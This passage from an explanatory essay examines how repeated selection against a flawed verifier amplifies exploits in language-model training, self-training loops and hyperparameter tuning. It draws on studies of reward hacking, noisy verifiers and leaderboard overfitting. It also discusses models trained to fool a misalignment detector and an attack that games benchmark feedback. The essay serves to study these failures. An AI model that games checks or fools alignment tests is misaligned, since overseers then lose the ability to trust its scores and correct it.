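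A generator with only three possible answers (one correct, one exploit and one rejected), each with its own adjustable weight, shows how the terms interact. If q is the exploit's share of accepted answers, the bias is 2q and the leakage is −1, so q grows only if it starts above one half. If q starts at 1%, as in the example above, it falls to about 0.003% by the time 99% of answers pass, far lower than exact conditioning would give.

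Neural networks use the same weights for many answers. If the changes that teach a generator to write cheap dispatch plans also teach it to rely on a power station that the world model overrates, the leakage is positive and a small share of exploits can grow. The outcome can also depend on the initial share of exploits. In the paper's simulated learning problem, correctness rose throughout training when exploits began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell from the start when they began at 50%.

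The paper also tests a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were exploits and 40% would fail the verifier. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

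If the model began with the same mixture as its demonstrations, exact conditioning would have left about half of its answers correct. Measured across three classes (correct answers, exploits and rejections), the actual change was only about 1.1 nats, equivalent to seven candidates. The full divergence may be larger because this measure ignores differences within each class. A best-of-7 search with ties broken at random would have left correct answers and exploits about equally common, so converting the change to a number of candidates greatly understates the exploitation here. The researchers deliberately planted the exploit and made it as common as the right answer, so the result doesn't show how often a rare exploit takes over.

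Engineers can't, in general, detect the problem from the training record, even if it contains every prompt, answer, verdict and weight update. If some of the accepted answers were wrong instead of right, the verdicts would be the same, and so would the updates and the rest of the record. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer exploits without risking correct answers. Engineers need information from outside the verifier. When the researchers checked every accepted answer for true correctness and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of test answers were correct. Checking only a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

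### Does training only sharpen the base?

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing answers more likely, the search it hides is equivalent to some practical number of draws from the base model, which we could in principle estimate. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than this. Much of their evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k draws is correct.

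Yue and colleagues compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one draw, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of draws. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 draws. During one training run, the share of training problems solved with one draw rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 draws fell. Adding a small KL penalty didn't preserve the base model's coverage. The share solved with one draw stayed about the same, and the share solved within 128 draws was much lower than without the penalty.

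They concluded that training makes the model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but that it also loses some of those solutions. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison on two smaller models and also found that accuracy improved but coverage did not.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that allowing many draws rewards guessing. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting it in 1,024 draws. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model solves it in at least a set fraction of its draws, which changes how training algorithms rank. But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They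 saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening can itself create new abilities. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, completes a five-step task 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% brings this to 16.8%. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains tracked the product of the single-step success rates, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

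Part of this disagreement is about how many draws must fail before a problem counts as beyond a model. Wang and colleagues set the number at 128, which suggests a success rate below about 2.3%. By that standard the five-step task is impossible for the base model. But Yue and colleagues consider 1,024 draws realistic, and with that many the base model would solve the task 92% of the time. They acknowledge that with an astronomical number of draws even random text would contain the right answer, so an ability can only be "new" relative to some practical number of draws.

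The compounding still matters for a search budget. Making each step about 2.3 times as likely makes a five-step solution 69 times as likely and a twenty-step solution 23 million times as likely. An exploit made up of steps that training rewarded separately could become more common in the same way, even if the verifier never scored the whole exploit during training.

Other results also suggest that training can take a model well beyond what the base model does in practice. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 draws each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for gains beyond the base model from a curriculum that grades problems by how each model performs over many draws.

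Studies of models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be right, because they concern different parts of the computation.

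A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that how much search reinforcement learning stores in a generator depends on the task. Training sharpens what the base model already does well and may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence. If the base model never produces a correct answer, training can't make progress because there is nothing to reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already covers the desired answers well. This dependence on the task and the base model seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. The results of Yue and colleagues are strong for the models and training runs they tested, but they left open whether much more training would lead to different results.

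### Reading stored tries from pass@k

Pass@k also gives a more direct estimate of stored search than divergence does. If training raises the success rate on a problem from p to p′, one trained draw is worth

$$n=\frac{\log(1-p')}{\log(1-p)}$$

base draws. A problem that goes from 0.1% to 90% has stored about 2,300 tries, and one that goes from 50% to 90% has stored just over three. A problem that the trained generator solves less often than the base has an n below 1. A single figure for a whole generator hides these differences.

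For the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, one trained draw was worth fewer than 256 base draws on average. If all the training problems had been equally hard, the rise in pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% would make one trained draw worth only 1.8 base draws. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the figure, but it is still far below the billions that converting a divergence into draws can produce.

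An operator also can't multiply this figure by the search budget. The two pass@k curves cross at perhaps 100 draws, and at that point the trained model solves no more problems than the base model. The trained model's draws are more alike, so each extra one adds less.

These figures all describe the search for correct answers, but a search budget is supposed to limit exploits. In the last row of the earlier table, training made exploits 100,000 times as common and eliminated correct answers, so pass@k would show only a loss of ability. If the operator used the verifier to decide which answers were correct, pass@k would be 100% for every row.

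## How does selection add up over rounds of self-training?

Engineers usually distil a search more than once. In each round, they sample candidates from the generator, keep those the verifier accepts or ranks highest, and fine-tune the generator on them. Each round's search is small, but every round after the first starts from a generator already trained on earlier selections.

The loop has had several names. Expert iteration, from 2017 work on board games, alternates between searching for better moves and training a model to imitate them. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) retrains a language model on its own solutions that reached the known answer. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023) keeps the model outputs that a reward model scores above a threshold, and raises the threshold as training goes on.

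Recent systems still use the loop. Sessa and colleagues report that Google fine-tuned its Gemma 1.1 models with an iterated form of their best-of-n distillation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes formal proofs, learned partly from its own checked proofs. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a slowly updated copy of the model generates new problems each round, supplies training targets and evaluates the data. Because the copy averages over many training steps, only improvements that persist across batches enter the cycle, but persistent errors should enter it too.

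### Ten rounds of best-of-eight

Distilling a best-of-16 search into a generator and then taking the best of 16 new plans is equivalent to taking the best of 256 plans from the original generator, and each further round multiplies the count by 16. If plans are ranked by their percentile among the original generator's plans, the best of n draws has rank u or lower with probability $u^n$. A second round makes this probability $(u^n)^n=u^{n^2}$, and M rounds make it $u^{n^M}$, so the generator after M rounds is equivalent to a best-of-$n^M$ search over the original. This assumes perfect distillation and no tied scores.

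Suppose the grid operator's engineers run ten rounds of best-of-8. For each round, they report a KL divergence of log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2 nats, from the generator that round started with. The table also tracks an exploit that starts as one plan in a million and scores higher than all other plans.

| Rounds | Equivalent search over the original | Sum of reported divergences | Divergence from the original | Chance that one plan is an exploit |
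|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 8 | 1.2 nats | 1.2 nats | 0.0008% |
| 3 | best of 512 | 3.6 nats | 5.2 nats | 0.05% |
| 5 | best of 32,768 | 6.0 nats | 9.4 nats | 3% |
| 6 | best of 262,144 | 7.2 nats | 11.5 nats | 23% |
| 7 | best of 2.1 million | 8.4 nats | 13.6 nats | 88% |
| 10 | best of 1.07 billion | 12.0 nats | 19.8 nats | nearly 100% |

The reports add up to less than the total selection, as they do for training followed by a search, because each one averages over the plans from its own round instead of the final plans. Measured on the final plans, each of the first eight rounds contributes close to log 8, or 2.08 nats, the ninth contributes 1.97, and the last contributes 1.2.

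Engineers who watch the exploit rate would see little for four rounds and then a sudden jump, though nothing about the procedure has changed.

Sessa and colleagues use the multiplication deliberately. A small n takes little compute and keeps training stable, and repeating it means that nobody has to choose, or record, a large N. On their summarization task, the reward levelled off when they trained toward a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, sooner for smaller targets, while repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising it. The reward gained per nat of divergence from the original model was about the same either way. In the version for Gemma, the target was the best of two samples from a moving average of the model's own past weights. The divergence from the original model grew steadily, as we would expect if the equivalent number of candidates was multiplying.

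### Where repeated ranking ends

As the number of rounds $M$ grows, $u^{n^M}$ goes to zero for every rank below the top, so only the highest-scoring outputs remain in the limit. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loop converges when the set of outputs is finite and the original generator can produce all of them. It describes the limit as an equilibrium between two generators, each maximizing the average logarithm of its chance of scoring at least as well as the other.

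They also analyse a loop that mixes the original generator back in. Each round raises the best-of-n distribution, the current generator and the original to powers that add up to 1, then multiplies them together. With suitable powers, the loop's limit solves the same game with an added KL penalty for moving away from the original.

The percentile calculation shows how much of the original the mix needs. A generator equivalent to best-of-m has a density proportional to $u^{m-1}$, and best-of-8 from that generator has one proportional to $u^{8m-1}$. Give the best-of-8 distribution the power a and the original the power 1−a, and leave the current generator out. The original's density is constant, so the result is proportional to $u^{a(8m-1)}$, which is equivalent to best-of-m′ with

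$$m'=8am+1-a.$$

At a = 1/2, the equivalent search still grows about fourfold per round. It levels off only when a is below 1/8, reaching 4.5 candidates at a = 0.1. These figures treat ranks as continuous; with finitely many outputs, growth stops once the top ones dominate. A loop can therefore be pulled toward the original each round and still accumulate an enormous equivalent search.

### When filtering again adds nothing

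Suppose instead that the verifier only accepts or rejects, and always gives the same plan the same verdict. If the first round trains the generator to match the distribution of its accepted plans exactly, every plan in the second round passes, so retraining on them leaves the distribution unchanged. If one in 1,000 original plans passed, each plan from the trained generator replaces an average of 1,000 tries with the original, whether training runs for one round or a hundred. The share of exploits among the plans also stays the same after the first round.

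Gentler training takes several rounds to reach this ceiling. With best-of-8 and random tie-breaking, a pass rate of 0.1% rises to 40% after three rounds and 98% after four. The effect of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also accumulates if engineers measure the penalty from the latest model each round. Each round then multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, so M rounds at penalty strength β have the same optimum as one round at β/M. For example, two rounds at β = 0.2 raise the pass rate from 0.1% to 96%, as does one round at β = 0.1.

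The ceiling applies to one verifier on one set of problems. Suppose the engineers add a reserve-capacity check that only one in ten of the accepted plans passes. Training on the plans that pass adds log 10, or 2.3 nats. The reported divergences sum correctly in this case, because the chance of passing both checks is the pass rate on the first check times the pass rate on the second among plans that passed the first. The new check removes the exploits it can detect, but makes any flawed plan that passes both checks ten times as common.

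New problems also restart the selection, since a generator that passes every old problem may fail many new ones. If they are harder, the accepted answers may also be worse. Let α be the chance that an answer is correct, ε the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and ρ the overall pass rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of exploits among accepted answers as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

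If ε = 1% and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, exploits make up 1% of accepted answers on problems the generator gets right half the time, and 91% on problems it gets right once in 1,000 tries. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for the paper found more false ones on problems that had needed more attempts, and language-model judges underestimated the rate. A loop that moves on to harder problems as the easy ones run out could therefore train on a growing share of exploits, unless the generator improves fast enough to offset the added difficulty.

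The saturation argument also assumes that retraining reproduces the accepted outputs and nothing else. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a case where this assumption fails. Their generator is a fitted straight-line relationship plus random noise, and their verifier accepts data points within a fixed distance of its own estimate of the relationship. Refitting to the accepted points moves the generator toward that estimate. The refitted generator adds fresh noise, so the verifier rejects some of the new points, and refitting to the rest moves the generator again. The fit converges to the centre of what the verifier accepts, even when the true relationship lies elsewhere in the accepted range. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the fit ends up. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the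 fit ended at the verifier's estimate instead of the true value.

Fine-tuned language models also still produce some outputs that are rejected, so a fixed accept-or-reject verifier probably continues to exert some selection pressure on them. How much depends on which accepted outputs training reinforces most, and we can't determine that from the linear model.

### Noisy verdicts

Some verifier errors are chance events, as when a language-model judge gives different verdicts on the same answer. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Keeping the accepted answers changes the odds by

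$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

With a deterministic verifier, this factor applies only once, because the surviving answers all pass again, making t and f both 1. If every verdict is a fresh random draw with the same t and f, the factor applies in every round. Suppose half the answers are correct at the start, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The odds that an answer is correct triple each round and reach 243 to 1 after five rounds, so 99.6% of the remaining answers are correct.

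Now suppose that the wrong answers are exploits that always pass, so f = 1, while the verifier still rejects a correct answer one time in ten at random. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9. If exploits start as 1% of the answers, they make up 2.8% after ten rounds and 66% after fifty. Their share grows because they pass more reliably than correct answers, even if no exploit scores higher than a correct answer.

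*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same dividing line in a model of reinforcement learning, where wrong answers disappear if t exceeds f and become dominant if f exceeds t. Purely random errors seem fairly harmless in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), peak reward on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts of each kind wrong and 0.869 with 30% wrong, though each setting had only about one training run.

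Engineers can also query a noisy verifier several times within one round. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this and keeps only answers with a high enough share of favourable verdicts. The verifier's accuracy rises with the threshold. The rule for combining verdicts matters a great deal. At f = 0.3, a wrong answer passes all five independent checks 0.2% of the time, but passes at least one 83% of the time. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports on a loop without retraining, in which six medical image models revised their answers over five turns, with a fresh verdict each time. By the fifth turn, 76–98.5% of the cases that began with a wrong answer had received at least one false acceptance.

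The formula with constant rates also doesn't account for changes in the generator. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used one fixed verifier to check different-sized models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. A loop that improves its generator may therefore also raise f.

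### How far real loops fall short

By the ideal formula, a year of monthly retraining on the grid operator's best-of-16 winners is equivalent to a search over 281 trillion plans, but the verifier checked only 5,840. The generator could learn about the best of 281 trillion plans only by generalizing from those verdicts, so it can't have learned about an exploit that didn't resemble any plan the verifier checked.

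With finite samples, chance determines whether a rare exploit becomes more common. Suppose a round draws eight plans for each of 10,000 simulated days. A one-in-a-million exploit has only about an 8% chance of appearing among the 80,000 plans. If it does appear, it is selected as that day's best plan and becomes one of 10,000 training examples, which is a hundredfold increase in its frequency. Otherwise, the training data contains no example of it. The average increase over many runs is eightfold, as theory predicts, but hardly any individual run is close to that average.

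Training also copies the selected distribution imperfectly, and successive rounds tend to make a generator's outputs more alike, so the next search has less variety to select from. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) measured the share of problems solved within eight draws in a STaR loop. Averaged over four independent training runs, the first round added 7.2 points on easy problems and the second added 1.9. On hard problems, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8. Gains shrank in every run, so the exponential growth in the ideal calculation is better treated as an upper bound than as a prediction.

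### Verifier errors over several rounds

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) bears on what happens to errors that the filter can't detect. It ran five rounds of self-training on grade-school problems under several filters and tested each model on MATH-500, a harder set on which the starting model scored 45.5%.

| Filter | Best score in any round | After five rounds |
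|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Majority vote | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer and sound reasoning | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The reasoning checks rejected about 34% of first-round solutions that had reached the right answer. Among solutions with right answers, the share that passed these checks stayed flat or drifted down over the rounds under the answer-only filter, but rose when the filter included the checks. This fits the saturation argument fairly well. The answer-only filter couldn't remove the faulty reasoning, but applying it repeatedly didn't make that reasoning become dominant.

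False acceptances also seem to harm filtered training more than false rejections do. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested this for code, with training sets of equal size and eight runs per condition. Adding false acceptances at a 25% dose lowered performance on held-out problems by 1.58 percentage points, while withholding three quarters of the correct solutions lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Correct solutions to the same problem are largely interchangeable, so losing some has little effect.

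Rajput and colleagues compared true and apparent error over several rounds. A small model answered grade-school mathematics questions, a verifier without access to the correct answers judged its responses, and the researchers retrained the model on a stronger model's corrections of the rejected responses. The error in the delivered answers stayed near 3% as measured by the verifier, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The retraining made the model worse, but this did not show up in the verifier's figures. The experiment shows how far a loop's measured error can fall below its true error. It provides little evidence about whether exploits accumulate, because it was a single run that trained only on corrections.

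The researchers tested a loop that also trains on accepted answers only in simulation, using a ten-way classification task and a verifier that accepts any answer for inputs in one region. After eight rounds, the delivered error averaged 29.6% over 20 runs, compared with 24.9% for training on corrections alone and 33.4% for no training. Training on accepted errors slowed the improvement but didn't reverse it, although the researchers had predicted that it might.

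Reinforcement learning on real, leaky test suites gives similar results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, tracked the share of false acceptances in three model families. The share stayed flat in two families and fell in the third, and doubling the length of training did not change the flat result. Close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. The suites accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones. Under that condition, *Rate or Fate?* predicts no growth on average.

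With a graded reward model, results depend heavily on what carries over between rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected new judgments on the latest generator's outputs and trained a new reward model. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed when they pooled all the judgments and restarted the generator from its original weights each time. However, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained.

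Continuing from the previous round's generator worked much worse than restarting from the original. The generator drifted further from the original over the rounds, and after it exploited the reward model again in the second round, it never recovered. Its average true reward was no better than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting discards the search stored in the generator's weights, along with any useful skill the earlier rounds added, but the new reward model keeps what the engineers have learned about its errors.

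## How much selection do developers add by tuning?

Restarting a generator from its original weights discards the search stored in its updated weights, but engineers still choose the prompt, the random seed, the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) and the hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate). If they choose whatever gives the highest verifier score, they are running a best-of-n search in which each candidate is a whole generator, and a count of plans per evening doesn't include that search.

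### Choosing the best of 200 configurations

If the grid operator's engineers try 200 configurations and deploy the one that scores highest, their choice can carry at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information about the verifier into the deployed generator. Training on a million accept-or-reject verdicts could carry up to a million bits.

Even a few bits of selection can make exploits much more likely. As with best-of-n, choosing among 200 configurations can make a plan up to 200 times as likely as it was on average across them. Suppose 199 of the configurations never rely on the overrated gas station, and one, whose prompt happens to favor fast-ramping plants, does so in a fifth of its plans. If the engineers pick a configuration at random, the chance that an evening's 16 plans include an exploit is 0.5%. If they choose the flawed configuration because its plans look cheap, the chance is 97%.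 But if all 200 configurations produce exploits at about the same rate, choosing among them can hardly change that rate.

Selection also inflates the winner's score through luck. Suppose the engineers score K configurations on a limited set of test days, and the noise in each score is roughly normal with standard deviation σ. Write M for the largest of the K noise terms. For any positive λ,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathrm{E}[M]}\ \le\ \mathrm{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda M}\right]\ \le\ K e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2},$$

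because the exponential of the largest term is no more than the sum of the exponentials of all K. Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives

$$\mathrm{E}[M]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}.$$

The winner's own noise can't exceed M, so the bound also limits how much luck inflates its score on average. It holds even if all the configurations share the same test days. With 1,000 days and a true pass rate of 90%, σ is 0.95 percentage points, and the bound for 200 configurations is 3.1 points. If the configurations were all equally good and their noise independent, the winner would look about 2.6 points better than it is.

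Scoring the winner again on new days removes this inflation, but not the passes that rely on the gas station, because the verifier makes the same mistake on those days too.

### Selecting with a test or training on it

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated whether selecting models with a misalignment detector is as dangerous as training on it. Such a detector tries to reveal whether a trained model has aims that its developers didn't intend. Training a model to pass the detector's test may teach it only to pass the test. One side argued that using the detector to accept or reject finished models is different from training on it.

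Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one without such aims, and 10% of the ideas work. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 finished models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, but 9 of the 90 misaligned models also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Developers who discard each failure and try another idea at random will train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

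Now suppose the developers add the test to the training objective, and that the test is easy to fool, in that a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails pass while staying misaligned. Training would probably make that change, so nearly all the models would pass and about 10% would be aligned, as before. The argument's proponent acknowledges that this 10% is a guess about the path training takes, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

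He also grants that selection achieves little with poor candidates and a poor test. If 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%.

Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, and they usually keep the highest scorer rather than the first model that passes. Keeping the highest scorer can be much worse than accepting any model that passes. With 200 ideas from the first list, about 18 aligned and 18 misaligned models would pass. If just one of the misaligned models fools the test well enough to get the top score, developers will keep that model.

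The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, either every idea works, with probability 10%, or none does. Developers who keep trying until something passes will get a pass in both cases, so a pass is not evidence that the ideas work, and the probability that they do stays at 10%. Only the number of failures before the pass is informative.

The main reply in the debate was that developers can't sort tests neatly into those they train on and those they hold back. Almost anything in a training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, and pretraining data may already contain examples of the test. The reply starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule,

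$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})},$$

and points out that training can change both factors on the right. Training on the test tends to push the first toward 1, which makes a pass uninformative. But it may also raise the share of aligned models, especially if it comes early, before a model is capable of fooling the test.

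In the first example, training on the test would have to raise that share from 10% to more than 50% to beat selection. In the pessimistic example, any share above 2% would be enough. So the case for holding a test back is strong when the test is good and a fair share of candidates are sound, and weak when neither is true.

### What repeated testing has done to benchmarks

Another argument for selection comes from experience. Machine-learning researchers routinely tune on *validation sets*, data kept out of training for comparing models, and seem to overfit them much less than they overfit training data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the difference with 36,000 models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run, they drew 30 random configurations, including the seed, and chose a winner once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. As a check, they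 also trained models on the test set. The first two columns of figures give the test accuracy of the best architecture on three of their five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on the test set | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (signals based on digits) | 64.6% | 65.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 86.2% | 87.2% | at least 98.9% |

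On the two image benchmarks, both rules usually picked the same configuration or nearly equal ones, and tuning on the test set didn't change the ranking of architectures. However, the experiment covers a weak kind of tuning. Fregonara and colleagues note that random search doesn't learn from earlier trials and that 30 trials is a small budget.

Older evidence covers many years of tuning by a whole research community. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks from the original sources. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but models that scored higher on the old test sets lost less. Each extra point on the old sets went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning had caused the drop, the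 later models would have lost the most, because they had gone through more of it. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the effect is small partly because models make similar mistakes. On average, any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Luck that two models share doesn't change which one scores higher, so choosing among similar models leaves less noise to exploit. The size of ImageNet's validation set also helps. Even ignoring similarity, its 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that every measurement is that close, provided that nobody used the images to choose the models.

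Tuning is riskier on smaller data sets. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, leaving out those in which tuning barely improved true performance. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final configuration did as well on new data as any configuration that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse on new data than the default or the first configuration tried.

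All these studies concern chance in which examples ended up in the test set. They provide little evidence about tuning that exploits a verifier's systematic errors, because the new examples had the same kind of labels as the old ones. If the grid operator's engineers repeated Recht's experiment with new days but the same flawed world model, a configuration that relied on the gas station would keep its high score.

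### When each choice builds on the last

The bound for the best of K configurations assumes that the engineers fixed the list in advance. Suppose instead that they try ten on-off options, none of which affects quality, switching one at a time and keeping each change if it raises the score on the same test days. They score only 11 configurations but could have ended at any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each option contributes equal, independent noise, the final score overstates quality by 2.5σ on average, where σ is again the noise in one configuration's score. The best of 11 independent configurations fixed in advance would overstate it by 1.6σ, and matching 2.5σ would take about 100 of them. With 200 options, the average overstatement is 11σ for switching one at a time and 2.7σ for a fixed list of the same length.

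The general theory follows the same pattern. For k models and n test examples, Mania and colleagues put the possible error at about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ when the models don't depend on the test results, and as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$ when they do.

Researchers attribute the good record of public benchmarks partly to how people use them. If developers react only to clear improvements on the previous best, few results influence what they try next. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. To stay reliable over k submissions, the test set has to grow only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k if the number of criteria is itself about log k.

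Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, kept the rules that the feedback favored, and combined them by majority vote. When the feedback included task-by-task scores for submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 88–100% of trials. When the feedback was limited to new records in the overall score, this happened in 1–76% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. It might arise for the grid operator's engineers, since their verifier reports overloads, unmet demand and cost separately.

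### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The evidence from a commercial leaderboard is more worrying than that from the image benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns their votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

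To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so noise could explain the gap. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that difference may be real. If so, picking the better version is sensible development, but its published score is still likely to be too high.

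Private testing also supplies training data. Testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts that the researchers collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment with a fixed training budget, increasing the proportion of Arena data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The results suggest that training on the leaderboard's data causes the larger distortion, and that private testing is partly a way to get that data.

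### Trials that nobody records

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because they appeared on a public site, but most tuning leaves no public record. Boulesteix and Eugster (2013), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, describe a field in which hundreds of articles over twelve years each claimed that a new method for classifying gene-expression data outperformed the existing ones. They blame several kinds of selection. Researchers look for a data set, or a way of filtering one, that makes their method win, and they adjust the method to their example data as they develop it. They also look for bugs when their own method does badly, but not when a competitor's does.

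None of this requires dishonesty, and for much of it no one could list the trials. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that independently have the same bad idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one tunes the method until it seems to work. Even if the two successful teams report their own trials accurately, readers will not know about the other eight.

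Another reason choices made after seeing the data are hard to count is that the relevant count includes options the developers would have tried if the scores had come out differently. An engineer who looks at one result and makes one change has scored two configurations, but a different result might have led to any of a dozen changes. Decisions about cleaning and filtering the data raise the same problem, since they also act as hyperparameters. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), researchers have no agreed remedy for tuning that overfits in this way.

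Software agents now do some of this tuning unattended, which could at least produce a complete log of the trials. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve such runs on recordings of Quran recitation and recommends held-out evaluation as the default. But more trials don't make the winning candidate more meaningful. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that near a strong baseline, the differences between candidates are often within the evaluation's noise.

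An agent's log also begins after people have chosen the agent's model and settings. Boulesteix and Eugster point out that a standard parameter value usually became standard because it gave better results than the alternatives, and that most of those comparisons remain unpublished. An engineer who accepts every default still inherits that selection. If earlier developers compared the alternatives using the same verifier, or one with the same flaw, the defaults may already favor exploits of that flaw.

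## Can a generator know a verifier it was never trained on?

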